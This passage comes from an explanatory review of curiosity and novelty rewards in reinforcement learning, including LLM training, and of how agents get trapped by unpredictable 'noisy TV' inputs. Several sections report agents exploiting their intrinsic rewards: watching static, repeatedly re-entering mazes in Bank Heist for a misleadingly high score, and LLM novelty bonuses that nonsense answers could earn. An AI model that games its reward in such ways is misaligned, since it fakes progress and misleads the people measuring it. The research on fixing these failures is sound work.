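Dai and colleagues warn that an unlimited bonus could lead the model to write improbable, low-quality text, so they cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward and shrink its weight during training. The cap prevents the bonus from turning the penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. The bonus is still useful because it favours unusual correct answers and penalises confident wrong answers most.

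The cap does not fully remove the incentive, because one of their two training methods scores each answer relative to its group, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the spread. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong and score −1, and their bonuses, all below the cap, are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The first three answers total −0.9 each and the fourth totals −0.7. After division by the spread, the fourth answer gets as strong a push as a single correct answer among three wrong ones would get, whether it contains a promising new idea or just odd wording.

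The measured harm is modest. Dai and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 48.2% without the bonus and 50.6% with a bonus that started strong and then dropped sharply. When they kept the bonus at full strength throughout, the score was again 48.2%, and the entropy of the model's output kept fluctuating.

A more telling measure is how often at least one of sixteen answers was correct, because variety should help most there. With the constant bonus, this rate fell from 41.9% to 39.0% on the 2024 AIME math competition and from 39.2% to 36.2% on the 2025 one. Each competition has only 30 problems, so each drop amounts to about one problem. These results don't suggest that the extra variety helped, but the drops are too small to show that it did harm.

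Mistral's paper *Magistral* (2025) describes a clearer failure. The researchers tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probabilities more evenly. When they trained a small model on mathematics alone, entropy fell despite the bonus, but when they added programming problems, entropy rose out of control at the same bonus strength. They dropped the bonus and adjusted a limit in the training algorithm instead. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that such bonuses often help little because a language model has an enormous number of possible responses, very few of which are right.

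These results show unstable training and missing gains, but no model that kept producing random text at the expense of correct answers. They are therefore weaker evidence of fixation than an agent pacing between two rooms in a game. Precautions may partly explain this. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also rewards a model for improbable text, but subtracts a penalty so that a few extremely unlikely tokens cannot dominate the reward. Surprise spread evenly over a whole answer would presumably avoid that penalty.

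The problem remains when novelty is measured another way. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes an optional bonus for answers whose internal representations in the model differ from those of other answers to the same prompt. The researchers rescale this bonus to a standard average and spread, so it does not fade during training. Some answer is always the most unusual, and a nonsense answer could earn the bonus.

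The criticism by Amayuelas and colleagues fits some bonuses less well than others. The method of Dai and colleagues includes a second bonus, which the model receives when several predictors disagree about the reward an answer will earn. That reward comes from a checking program outside the model, so the predictors are arguably predicting something about the environment. Their average disagreement fell steadily during training, as it should if the bonus rewards ignorance that learning can remove.

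Meeting the four conditions for curiosity would not protect an agent from noise either. Amayuelas and colleagues allow the expected improvement to be measured by prediction error, which does not fade on a random signal. They say that a system called WorldLLM meets all four conditions, and report that prediction error worked better in it than a reward for learning progress, which was hard to estimate. On an ordinary computer, an agent rewarded for its error in predicting what a command prints could keep earning reward by repeatedly requesting random numbers.

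## Rewards that filter observations or count visits

Some designers still reward prediction error or novelty but change the inputs used to compute the reward. If those inputs leave out the static on a TV, the static can't keep the agent watching. It is hard to remove the static without also removing things the agent should explore.

### Inverse-dynamics features

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would watch the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it. They argue that the reward should depend only on things that the agent controls or that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

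Their method uses three networks. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, its features. An inverse model uses the features of two successive images to predict which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts both networks to improve this prediction. When the agent turns left, the walls shift to the right in its view, so the features need to record where the walls are. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so recording them does not help predict the action. A forward model predicts the features of the next image from the current features and the action, and the squared error of this prediction is the intrinsic reward.

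In 2017, Pathak and colleagues tested inverse-dynamics features against noise that the agent could not influence. They replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a nine-room maze built on the game Doom. The agent using these features still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

Noise triggered by the agent's actions passes the filter because it helps the inverse model identify those actions. Suppose pressing a button switches a TV to a random picture. A change of picture is then the best evidence that the agent pressed the button. The encoder processes each image separately, so the inverse model can detect the change only if the features distinguish the old picture from the new one. If the features recorded only whether a picture was light or dark, and both were equally common, the inverse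 model would miss half the presses. With ten equally common classes of picture, it would miss one in ten, so training favours finer distinctions.

However, the forward model has to predict the class of the new picture before it appears, which is impossible. With light and dark coded as 1 and 0, its squared error stays at 0.25, the same as for a random pixel. The features that best reveal the agent's action therefore also add noise to the reward.

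This is why the TV with a remote control slowed the agents in the 2018 maze experiment. It also helps explain why the agent in the mazes of Savinov and colleagues kept firing its gadget. That agent used inverse-dynamics features, and firing is one of its actions, so the features would likely encode the mark on the wall.

Later tests confirmed the weakness. In 2021 Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents playing Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Agents with inverse-dynamics features did badly when this action was available, though they did well without it.

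The same researchers found an unplanned trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite on the police. When the car leaves a maze at the side of the screen and returns, the banks move to new random places. An agent trained only on inverse-dynamics error endlessly left and re-entered mazes while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the explosions or where the banks would reappear. Its score rose because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

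Burda and colleagues warn that the filter may also remove important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. Another driver's car is one example, because an agent can usually work out how it steered without looking at other cars.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation computes an intrinsic reward from a single observation, without predicting the future. A target network with fixed random weights turns the observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to produce the same list from the same observation. The reward is the squared distance between the two lists.

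The right answer for a given image is always the same, and designers can build a predictor capable of producing it. The error on an image can therefore approach zero if the predictor trains on it often enough. Burda and colleagues checked that the error tracks rarity by training a predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with some examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error on new examples of it.

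In the digit test, ordinary training did not generalise well enough for the predictor to copy the target on every possible image. A very good predictor might learn to do so, which would leave no reward for anything new.

This design handles randomness among familiar sights. At the doorway that trapped the prediction-error agent in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this design doesn't have to predict which room comes next. Its reward there fades as both rooms become familiar through repeated visits. In 2018 it became the first agent to beat the average human score of 4,753 in the game without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

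Static is different because each screen of it is a new input. Even a small screen of 200 black or white pixels can show 2²⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so an agent could look a billion times and almost certainly never see the same one twice. The target's output for each picture is fixed, but the predictor has not been trained on that picture. The reward fades only if training on earlier screens lets the predictor predict the target's output for new ones, which is not guaranteed.

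Bhaskara and Wang showed in 2026 that the input to random network distillation strongly affects whether static captures the agent. They tested two versions in a grid world where half the cells show static, and measured how well the agent's world model learned the other half. When the input was the agent's position, the agent spent 53% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, and the model's final error there was 2.22. When the input was the 200 pixels, the static drew the agent in and the error was 6.84, close to the 7.07 that comes from predicting 0.5 for every pixel.

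Using position worked because the grid has only 900 cells, all of which eventually become familiar. But an agent that moved at random reached an error of 2.35, so even the better version improved little on random movement. A robot with a camera would also have to work out its position from the images before it could use this method.

Random network distillation also failed when Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested it with photographs in Mario and Space Invaders. They suggest that it remains vulnerable when a trap contains many novel states. Hou and colleagues object that the method needs massive amounts of data to reliably filter out noise, and that noise therefore dominates early exploration.

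The method also has a limit unrelated to noise. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, although using them earlier brings immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the intrinsic reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh this, so the agent rarely stumbled on the strategy.

### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

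A count-based reward takes a state and gives less for it each time the agent returns. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) describes two popular versions, where N is the number of visits to the state:

- β/√N, which falls gradually;
- 1 on the first visit and 0 on every later one.

Neither rule rewards unpredictability alone. A random pixel has only two states, so with β = 1 the gradual reward for looking at it falls below 0.25 after about 32 looks and keeps falling, whereas a reward based on squared prediction error would stay at 0.25.

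The number of different states matters much more. If a TV shows one of 50 pictures at random, each picture appears about once every 50 looks, so its count grows fifty times more slowly than a blank wall's. After 50 looks, the agent has seen about 32 of the pictures on average, and the next look still has a 36% chance of showing a new one. The table gives the gradual reward after 5,000 looks, again with β = 1.

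| What the agent watches | Different pictures | Average earlier views of each | Reward for the next look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 1 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| A random pixel | 2 | 2,500 | 0.02 |
| A TV with a few channels | 50 | 100 | 0.10 |
| A TV with many channels | 5,000 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Static on 200 pixels | 2²⁰⁰ | 0 | 1.00 |

The first-visit rule limits the total reward from the 50-picture TV to 50, which the agent collects in about 225 looks on average. With static, the first-visit rule does no better than the gradual rule, because almost every look is a first visit.

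A TV also multiplies the number of states wherever it is in view. A room with 100 positions has 100 states, but adding a TV that shows 50 different pictures raises that to 5,000. The agent can then earn novelty reward by walking around a room it already knows.

Exact counts have a more basic problem with camera images, which hardly ever repeat exactly, even without noise. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced exact counts with pseudo-counts. Their method uses a density model, which gives each image a probability based on the images so far. It calculates the pseudo-count from that probability before and after the model trains on the image once more.

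Suppose the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297. If these were shares of visits, they would equal N/n before the extra visit and (N + 1)/(n + 1) after it, where n is the total number of visits. Only N = 2 and n = 100 fit, so the pseudo-count is 2. In general,

pseudo-count = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after. The reward Bellemare and colleagues used was 0.05/√(pseudo-count + 0.01). This gives 0.5 for a completely new image, 0.05 for a pseudo-count of one and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of a hundred. Within 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, their agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

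Whether counts can handle noise in images depends on the density model, although Pathak and colleagues wrote that extending counts to images would not solve the problem. With a very simple model that treats 200 pixels of static as independent, training on one more screen after 20,000 raises the probability of that exact screen by only about 1%, which gives a pseudo-count of about 100. This new screen earns the low reward of a familiar one because the model has learned what static looks like in general. A model that memorised individual screens would give each new one a pseudo-count near zero.

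Even with the simple model, the novelty fades slowly. The pseudo-count grows by about one for every 200 screens, and with 10,000 noisy pixels the same increase would take 10,000 screens.

The theory also requires the density model to learn more slowly over time, according to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which used a neural network as the model. If the model always moved its estimates 1% of the way towards the latest image, no pseudo-count could exceed 99, even for an image that was always on the screen.

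Bellemare and colleagues proved that information gain about the density model is at most 1 divided by the pseudo-count. This links counting to learning, but the density model learns how often each image occurs, not how the environment works. If a TV had a million channels, the model would still have plenty to learn about how often each image appears long after there was nothing else to learn about the TV.

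Tests of exact counts have given mixed results. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which count-based agents reliably avoided noisy TVs in small grid worlds. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the count-based agent ended with an error of 5.59 on the learnable cells, far worse than random movement. They report that it spread its visits broadly, regardless of what could be learned. That can explain wasted steps, but it probably doesn't explain such a large error, since random network distillation on positions also favours rarely visited cells and reached 2.22. The count-based agent's error also varied widely across the five runs, from 4.6 to 6.9.

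### Episodic reachability

Savinov and colleagues proposed in 2018 to measure novelty by the effort of getting somewhere. Changing the channel takes one step, so the new picture should not count as novel, however strange it looks. At each step of an episode, which starts with an empty memory, the method works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current observation into 512 numbers.
2. A comparator estimates, for each observation in memory, the probability that it lies within a few steps of the current one. The standard setting was five steps.
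3. The method takes a value near the top of these estimates, the 90th percentile. The very highest would be too sensitive to a single mistake.
4. The intrinsic reward is α × (0.5 − that value), where α sets the scale.
5. If the reward is positive, the observation goes into memory.

A value of 0.1 means that the observation is probably far from those in memory, and the agent receives a reward of 0.4α. A value of 0.95 gives a reward of −0.45α, so the agent's total falls if it lingers in places similar to those in memory. The encoder and comparator learn from pairs of observations from the agent's own experience, some a few steps apart and others much further apart.

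In a maze with no task reward, this agent scored 475 for area covered, compared with 191 for an agent with no reward at all. It also did not develop the habit of firing the gadget.

The researchers then put the TV in the corner of the agent's view, as in their tests of prediction error. They trained the reachability networks either beforehand on random movement or throughout the agent's training on its current behaviour. For comparison, another agent earned its bonus for visiting new squares of the maze, which were identified from the agent's true coordinates. The table shows average task reward over 30 runs.

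| Maze and source of the bonus | No TV | Changes at every step | Changes on the agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, reachability trained beforehand | 26.2 | 18.7 | 13.1 to 19.8 |
| Easier, reachability trained throughout | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.5 to 26.6 |
| Easier, true coordinates | 56.7 | 38.8 | 37.1 to 39.3 |
| Harder, reachability trained beforehand | 24.7 | 13.4 | 7.4 to 13.8 |
| Harder, reachability trained throughout | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 to 20.5 |
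| Harder, true coordinates | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 to 36.3 |

Both reachability agents outscored the agents with prediction error or no bonus in every TV condition, but they still lost a good deal of their score. Some of this loss presumably occurred because the changing picture made it harder to navigate from the images, since the agent with true coordinates lost 31% to 35% of its score even though no TV can affect its bonus.

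When the picture changed at every step, the agent whose networks trained throughout lost 32% in the easier maze and 36% in the harder one. The agent with true coordinates lost about as much, so the noise seems to have done little damage to the reachability bonus itself. When the agent's action changed the picture, the losses rose to 36–56% in the easier maze and 49–69% in the harder one. The extra action alone does not explain these larger losses, because the agent with true coordinates had it too.

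Action-triggered noise probably gets through because of the pairs of observations used to train the comparator. A picture that changes only when the agent presses a button stays on the screen for a while, so observations close together in time usually share it. If the agent presses the button once in ten steps on average, the picture has a 59% chance of staying on the screen for five steps but only a 4% chance of staying for thirty. The comparator can therefore learn to treat a different picture as a sign of distance, and pressing the button then makes a familiar place look far away. A picture that changes at every step doesn't have this effect, because it is unrelated to how far apart two observations are.

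The scores fit this explanation. In the harder maze, the agent with pretrained networks scored 13.8 when the TV had three pictures, 10.2 when it had ten and 7.4 when it had thirty. With more pictures, a press is less likely to show one already in memory.

The method also slows training, which took 1.84 times as long as without a bonus, compared with 1.09 times for inverse-dynamics features. Its results also depend on where the networks are trained. When Savinov and colleagues used networks trained in a single room with unchanging wall textures, the agent's coverage of the maze fell to 43, below the 191 it achieved with no bonus.

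The memory is erased after each episode, so the agent can earn the full bonus for the same tour of the same maze every time, even when it has nothing left to learn there. Later episodic methods also erase the memory but often measure distance differently. Hou and colleagues describe a 2025 method that rewards the distance between the current observation and the most similar one in memory. They object that such methods rely on strong prior assumptions about the states. For example, if distance were measured on raw pixels, every new screen of static would be far from everything in memory and would earn a bonus.

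## Rewards for uncertainty that more data can remove

Neither filtering the input nor counting visits accounts for how much the agent still has to learn. A more direct remedy is to reward the agent only for uncertainty that further experience can remove. An ideal learner would then get no reward from noise. Real agents have to estimate how much of their uncertainty is removable, and errors in that estimate can still let noise capture them.

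### Splitting surprise into information and noise

Let x be the next observation and θ everything the agent doesn't know about how its environment works. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, express the expected information gain as the mutual information between x and θ, which is how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is the same in both directions. The information x gives about θ therefore equals the entropy of x minus the average entropy x would still have if the agent knew θ. Rearranging gives the identity stated earlier:

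total predictive entropy = expected information gain + average entropy of the noise

An agent rewarded for surprise earns both terms on the right. An agent rewarded for information gain earns only the first.

An agent is about to flip a coin of unknown bias and considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. The expected surprise of the first flip is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit of information under natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) If the agent knew the bias, the expected surprise would be exactly 0.5 nats, averaged across all possible biases. The difference, about 0.19 nats, is the information the agent expects to gain about the bias from the flip.

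The table shows what happens as the agent flips a coin that turns out to be fair, with half of the flips so far landing heads.

| Flips so far | Expected surprise of the next flip | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.040 | 0.653 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.688 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 0.6926 |

After n flips, the information gain from the next flip is about 1/(2n) nats, because the variance of the agent's beliefs about the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A million flips would yield about 693,000 nats of surprise but only about 6 nats of information. The reward for information never reaches zero, but after 100 flips, anything that offers more than 0.005 nats per look is a better use of the agent's time.

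### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied what ideal agents would do with rewards of these two kinds. Such an agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and gives each one a weight. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write its prediction as

probability of an observation = sum over hypotheses of (weight × probability under that hypothesis)

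After each observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then divides by the probability the whole mixture gave it. Hypotheses that predicted better than average gain weight.

An entropy-seeking agent earns more reward the less probable its observations were under the mixture. An information-seeking agent's reward is the amount by which an observation reduces the entropy of its weights. This reward can be negative, for example when a run of heads makes the agent less sure that a coin is fair, but the expected reward is never below zero.

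In a deterministic world, every hypothesis gives each observation a probability of either 0 or 1. The noise term in the identity is then zero, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two kinds of agent coincide. They differ when they watch static. If every hypothesis gives each possible screen the same tiny probability, the entropy-seeking agent earns a large reward for every screen. But the multiplier for every weight is 1, so the weights don't change and the information-seeking agent earns nothing, even on its first look. If the hypotheses made different predictions about the static, the information-seeking agent would watch only until the evidence had settled between them.

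*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed the first knowledge-seeking agent, which was entropy-seeking. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that this agent works only in deterministic environments. He said it may mistake noise for information, "get addicted to it" and stare at a detuned television forever.

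In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced the entropy reward with information gain. They proved that the new agent doesn't count noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. Aslanides's mazes, in which two entropy-seeking agents became fixated on noise, illustrate the difference.

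These results concern agents that nobody could build, because their hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could generate. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how far such agents are from being computable. If an agent has a finite lifetime, a program could approach a nearly optimal policy by repeatedly revising its answer, but nobody could tell when the answer had become reliable, so practical agents need approximations.

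### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary neural network stores one number for each of its connections. A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution for each, so it can represent how unsure it is about the right value. Houthooft and colleagues used such a network as the agent's world model, with a mean and a standard deviation for every connection. Their reward is

total reward = task reward + β × KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

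where the beliefs are the network's distributions after and before it learns from the latest observation. Exact updating is infeasible, so the method finds the nearest distribution of this simple form.

They tested it on three simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. In one, a car had to rock its way out of a valley and earned a reward only when it escaped. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents rewarded for the prediction error of the same kind of network also did poorly. Agents rewarded for information gain reached the goal in most cases.

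This is good evidence that the reward helps with exploration, but it provides little information about how the reward handles noise, because none of the tasks contained a noisy TV. The networks were also small, with one or two hidden layers of at most 64 units, and the observations were short lists of numbers instead of images. Exploration also depends on how well the uncertainty is approximated. *VIME* treats the uncertainty about each connection as independent, and when *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced this with a richer distribution, exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested.

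### Disagreement among several models

Another approximation trains several ordinary models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five models that started from different random weights and learned from different random samples of the agent's experience. The reward is

intrinsic reward = average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction

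The formula does not include the actual outcome. In unexplored territory, the models have little data and their predictions differ. On a random signal, they all learn to predict the average, so their predictions converge even though they remain wrong.

Suppose each model's prediction for the random pixel from earlier is the share of ones in its own sample of n looks. The expected reward is then 0.2/n, which falls to 0.002 after 100 looks, while the reward for squared prediction error stays at 0.25.

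The researchers first tested the disagreement reward on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough experience, the disagreement reward fell almost to zero for both, while the prediction-error reward remained higher for the 1s. They then used a version of the maze that Burda and colleagues had built with a TV and a remote control. The disagreement agent did better than a prediction-error agent when the TV was present and about as well when it was absent. It also did better in Atari games with sticky actions, although it started more slowly in Pong.

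Pathak and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm facing a table of objects. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm rewarded for prediction error. It is unclear whether noise captured this last arm, because the researchers report only that its policy collapsed, and its training differed in more than the reward.

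Agreement among models does not prove that a signal is random. The same paper gives the example of a robot shaking a bunch of keys. Their movements follow the laws of physics but are extremely hard to predict. Models that are too weak for the task might all settle on the same poor guess, and the robot would stop playing with the keys even though a better model could have kept learning. Large networks can reach this kind of agreement early, and Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) warn in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the members of an ensemble often converge on the same outputs too soon.

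The method also needs a lot of computation. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble used for comparison had 26.47 million adjustable parameters, compared with 2.65 million for a single model. Methods that need less computation may not work as well. Pathak and colleagues tried getting varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units, but it explored less well than the ensemble.

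### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, used a single network with two outputs. One predicts the next observation and the other predicts the variance, which is how far off the first prediction is likely to be. The reward is

intrinsic reward = squared prediction error − η × predicted variance

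where η sets how much to subtract. To learn both outputs, the network minimises

squared error / predicted variance + λ × log(predicted variance)

A high predicted variance keeps the first term small when errors are large. The second term prevents the network from predicting a high variance everywhere. The best prediction of the variance is the average error divided by λ.

Once the network has learned a random pixel, the average squared error is 0.25. With λ = 1, the predicted variance is also 0.25, so the reward averages zero when η = 1. In their main video game experiments, the researchers used η = 2, which in theory turns the reward for the pixel into an average penalty of 0.25.

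More generally, the method should subtract η/λ times the noise. A ratio of 1 removes the noise exactly, and a lower ratio leaves some behind. The researchers tested different settings in Super Mario Bros., where they measured the distance travelled, and in a small grid of rooms, where they counted the new states the agent visited. The table orders their results by this ratio.

| η/λ | Mario, no TV | Mario, with TV | Grid, no TV | Grid, with TV |
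|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 598 | 641 | 115 | 107 |
| 10 | – | – | 100 | 92 |
| 5 | – | – | 100 | 70 |
| 2 | 616 | 715 | – | – |
| 1 | 725 | 814 | 85 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 568 | 516 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 | – | – |
| 0.1 | – | – | 44 | 3 |

Mario fits the theory well, since the TV reduced the distance only at ratios below 1. In the grid, however, a ratio of 1 left the agent almost completely trapped, and it took a ratio of about 10 to protect it. The researchers attributed this to the grid's sparse observations, which made the network less likely to predict uncertainty. A designer who doesn't know what kind of noise an agent will meet would therefore struggle to choose the setting in advance. Protecting against noise can also reduce performance when there is none. In Mario, the setting that did by far the best without the TV did worst with it.

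A second difficulty is that the variance output learns from the whole prediction error, including the part that more training would remove, so at first it can't separate that part from noise. In a new corridor, the error starts out large because the model hasn't been trained there. If the variance output adapts faster than the prediction improves, the method subtracts the reward for exploring the corridor along with the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation isn't guaranteed, and that the predicted variance may be unreliable in the unfamiliar places an exploring agent seeks out.

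### Methods that were supposed to be immune

The same paper compared variance subtraction with several older rewards. In the grid, an action that otherwise did nothing replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. This noise greatly reduced the number of states that a prediction-error agent visited, and an agent using random network distillation also did poorly. Agents using variance subtraction or ensemble disagreement were almost unaffected.

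The ensembles failed in Mario and Space Invaders, where the extra action brought up random photographs. Of the methods tested, only variance subtraction continued to explore well. In Mario, the ensembles did considerably worse when random pixels replaced the photographs. These results were unexpected because earlier studies had treated both ensembles and random network distillation as safe from noise.

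Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the same explanation as for random network distillation, that the trap contains too many novel states. The models' predictions of a random signal converge only after training on many examples of it in similar circumstances. When the agent presses the button twice in a row, the models have to predict the second picture from the first, a photograph that is new to all of them. Networks with different starting weights may well make different predictions from it, and the difference produces a reward.

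Suppose an agent stops watching a random pixel after 100 looks, when the disagreement reward has fallen to 0.002. If the pixel appears against 1,000 different backgrounds, and the models learn nothing about one background from the others, the agent needs 100,000 looks. With static, the background may never repeat, so the agent stops watching only if the models learn the general rule that the next picture is unpredictable.

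Rewarding exact information gain would not always keep an agent on task. If the agent believed that each of 1,000 coins had its own unknown bias, flipping them all would give it real information, even if that information was useless. This would not count as capture, because the agent would still be learning, but it would delay the task just as long.

The number of novel states cannot be the whole explanation, because the random numbers in the grid also produced a huge number of different observations, and the ensemble handled those. Its networks may generalise more easily across small grids of symbols than across photographs. The agents in the grid also received a task reward, while those in the video games had only intrinsic reward and so had no other incentive to leave the noise.

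Without a TV, variance subtraction explored these games less well than random network distillation or inverse-dynamics features, partly because it predicted raw pixels. In Bank Heist, two of its five runs explored well, two explored extremely well, and one gave up exploring after the agent discovered that the police don't chase a driver who robs no banks. An agent that combined variance subtraction with inverse-dynamics features also avoided the trap and covered more of the maze, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues reported in the 2021 version of their paper that it scored poorly at the game.

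### Explaining the noise in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues took a different approach that does not require estimating the size of the noise. In their example, someone bets that a die will land on 6 and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but it is easy to explain afterwards, because the die must have landed on another number. Someone who understands the game can explain every outcome this way, so an outcome that a learner cannot explain is a sign that there is something left to learn.

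Their method works as follows:

1. The agent acts and sees what happens.
2. A first network, the generator, looks at the old state, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers that should describe only the luck involved.
3. A second network, the reconstructor, uses the old state, the action and this list to reproduce the outcome.
4. A third network, the critic, estimates how much the list reveals about the old state and the action.

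The reward combines the last two steps:

intrinsic reward = weight × reconstruction error + dependence of the list on the state and action

For a random pixel, the list only needs to contain the pixel's value, 0 or 1. The reconstructor can then reproduce the pixel perfectly, so the reward falls to zero. The second term stops the generator from copying the entire outcome into the list, which would make the reward zero everywhere, including in places the agent had never explored. Including anything predictable from the state and action would make the list depend on them, so the reconstructor has to learn that part itself.

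Jarrett and colleagues proved that, if the weight is large enough, this reward is never smaller than the divergence between the real environment and the agent's model of it, which is the part of expected surprise that training can remove. The reward also reaches zero once the networks are perfect. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the right answer.

The researchers added the hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting learned features of its observations. They tested both versions in a maze with no task reward under four conditions: no noise, obstacles that moved at random, random pixels in a quarter of frames, and random pixels whenever the agent chose to stand still. Without noise, both versions explored the whole maze. The original agent got stuck watching the moving obstacles, and when standing still triggered the noise, it stood still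 endlessly. The hindsight version explored the whole maze in every condition, although it took slightly longer to adapt to the random pixels.

Burda and colleagues had not compared their pacing agent with one that played without sticky actions, which are random repetitions of the agent's previous action. Jarrett and colleagues tested both conditions in Montezuma's Revenge. With sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight version discovered most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two agents did equally well. This supports the view that sticky actions stopped the prediction-error agent, and it suggests that resistance to noise need not reduce exploration in an environment with little noise.

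The evidence from other games is weaker. The hindsight version scored higher in most of Atari's ten hardest exploration games, but the researchers ran each game only once. They also report much higher scores in Bank Heist and treat the score as a measure of exploration, but the trapped agent in the 2021 experiments scored well there too.

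## Rewards for learning progress, and comparisons under noise

A learner that cannot tell how much of its error is noise can still check whether the error is falling. A reward for learning progress measures that fall:

intrinsic reward = error before an update − error after it

In the corridor from the earlier example, where each visit reduces the error by a tenth, successive visits now earn rewards of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and their total can never exceed 1. The random pixel's average error is 0.25 before and after each update, so its average reward is zero. An agent rewarded for raw error switched to the pixel with 23% of the corridor's error remaining, but an agent rewarded for progress has no reason to switch, and after 40 visits only 1.5% of the error is left.

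With fifty corridors, the agent gets the most reward by next visiting the one it has visited least, so it keeps moving between them. It still has to find them, because it makes no progress in a corridor until it has started learning there. An agent standing at the pixel gets no reward, but it can't tell from the lack of reward where to go instead.

### Progress measured on the observation just learned

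The agent gets zero reward from the pixel only if it measures the second error on a fresh observation. In the simplest version of the reward, the agent measures both errors on the same observation, one before the model trains on it and one after.

Suppose the model predicts 0.5 and each update moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the value it has just seen. If the pixel shows 1, the prediction rises to 0.55, and the squared error on that 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. This looks like progress of 0.0475, as it would if the pixel had shown 0. But the model has learned nothing useful, and its expected error on the next look has risen slightly, to 0.2525. Over many looks, the false progress averages 0.05 per look. The corridor's reward falls below that after seven visits, so the pixel captures the agent again. Smaller updates would reduce the false progress but also slow learning in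 the corridor.

The problem fades if the updates shrink as evidence accumulates, as they do for an ideal Bayesian learner. After such a learner has seen ten flips of a fair coin, half of them heads, updating on the next flip improves its prediction of that same flip by about 0.074 nats. The flip's expected information gain is 0.040 nats. After 100 flips, the figures are 0.0097 and 0.005. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this kind of progress is, on average, at least as large as the information gain, and that the gap closes with more data. Their proof covers settings where each result depends only on the chosen action and some fixed hidden facts.

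They also propose a reward that avoids testing the model on what it has just learned. For each observation, the reward is the total improvement in the model's predictions of the rest of the run, compared with predictions made with that observation masked. In the same settings, this total is on average no larger than the information gain, because the model would have learned some of the same things from later observations. The two get closer as the run gets longer.

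Neither result extends to environments where the current state affects the next one. If a ball bounces in a random direction, seeing the bounce makes the ball's next position easier to predict, but it reveals nothing new about how balls bounce. The sum includes this improvement as progress, no matter how long the run is. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions can match information gain in every environment of this kind.

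They tested both progress rewards on three tasks: estimating a hidden function whose measurements were noisy in some places, cracking a code in the game Mastermind, and discovering the rules by which potions transform stones. In the noisy version of Mastermind, one colour never appeared in the code, and any peg of that colour changed to a random colour before the game scored the guess. Agents rewarded for surprise did worse than random choice in all the noisy tasks, while both progress rewards continued to work well. Without noise, rewarding surprise was nearly optimal in Mastermind.

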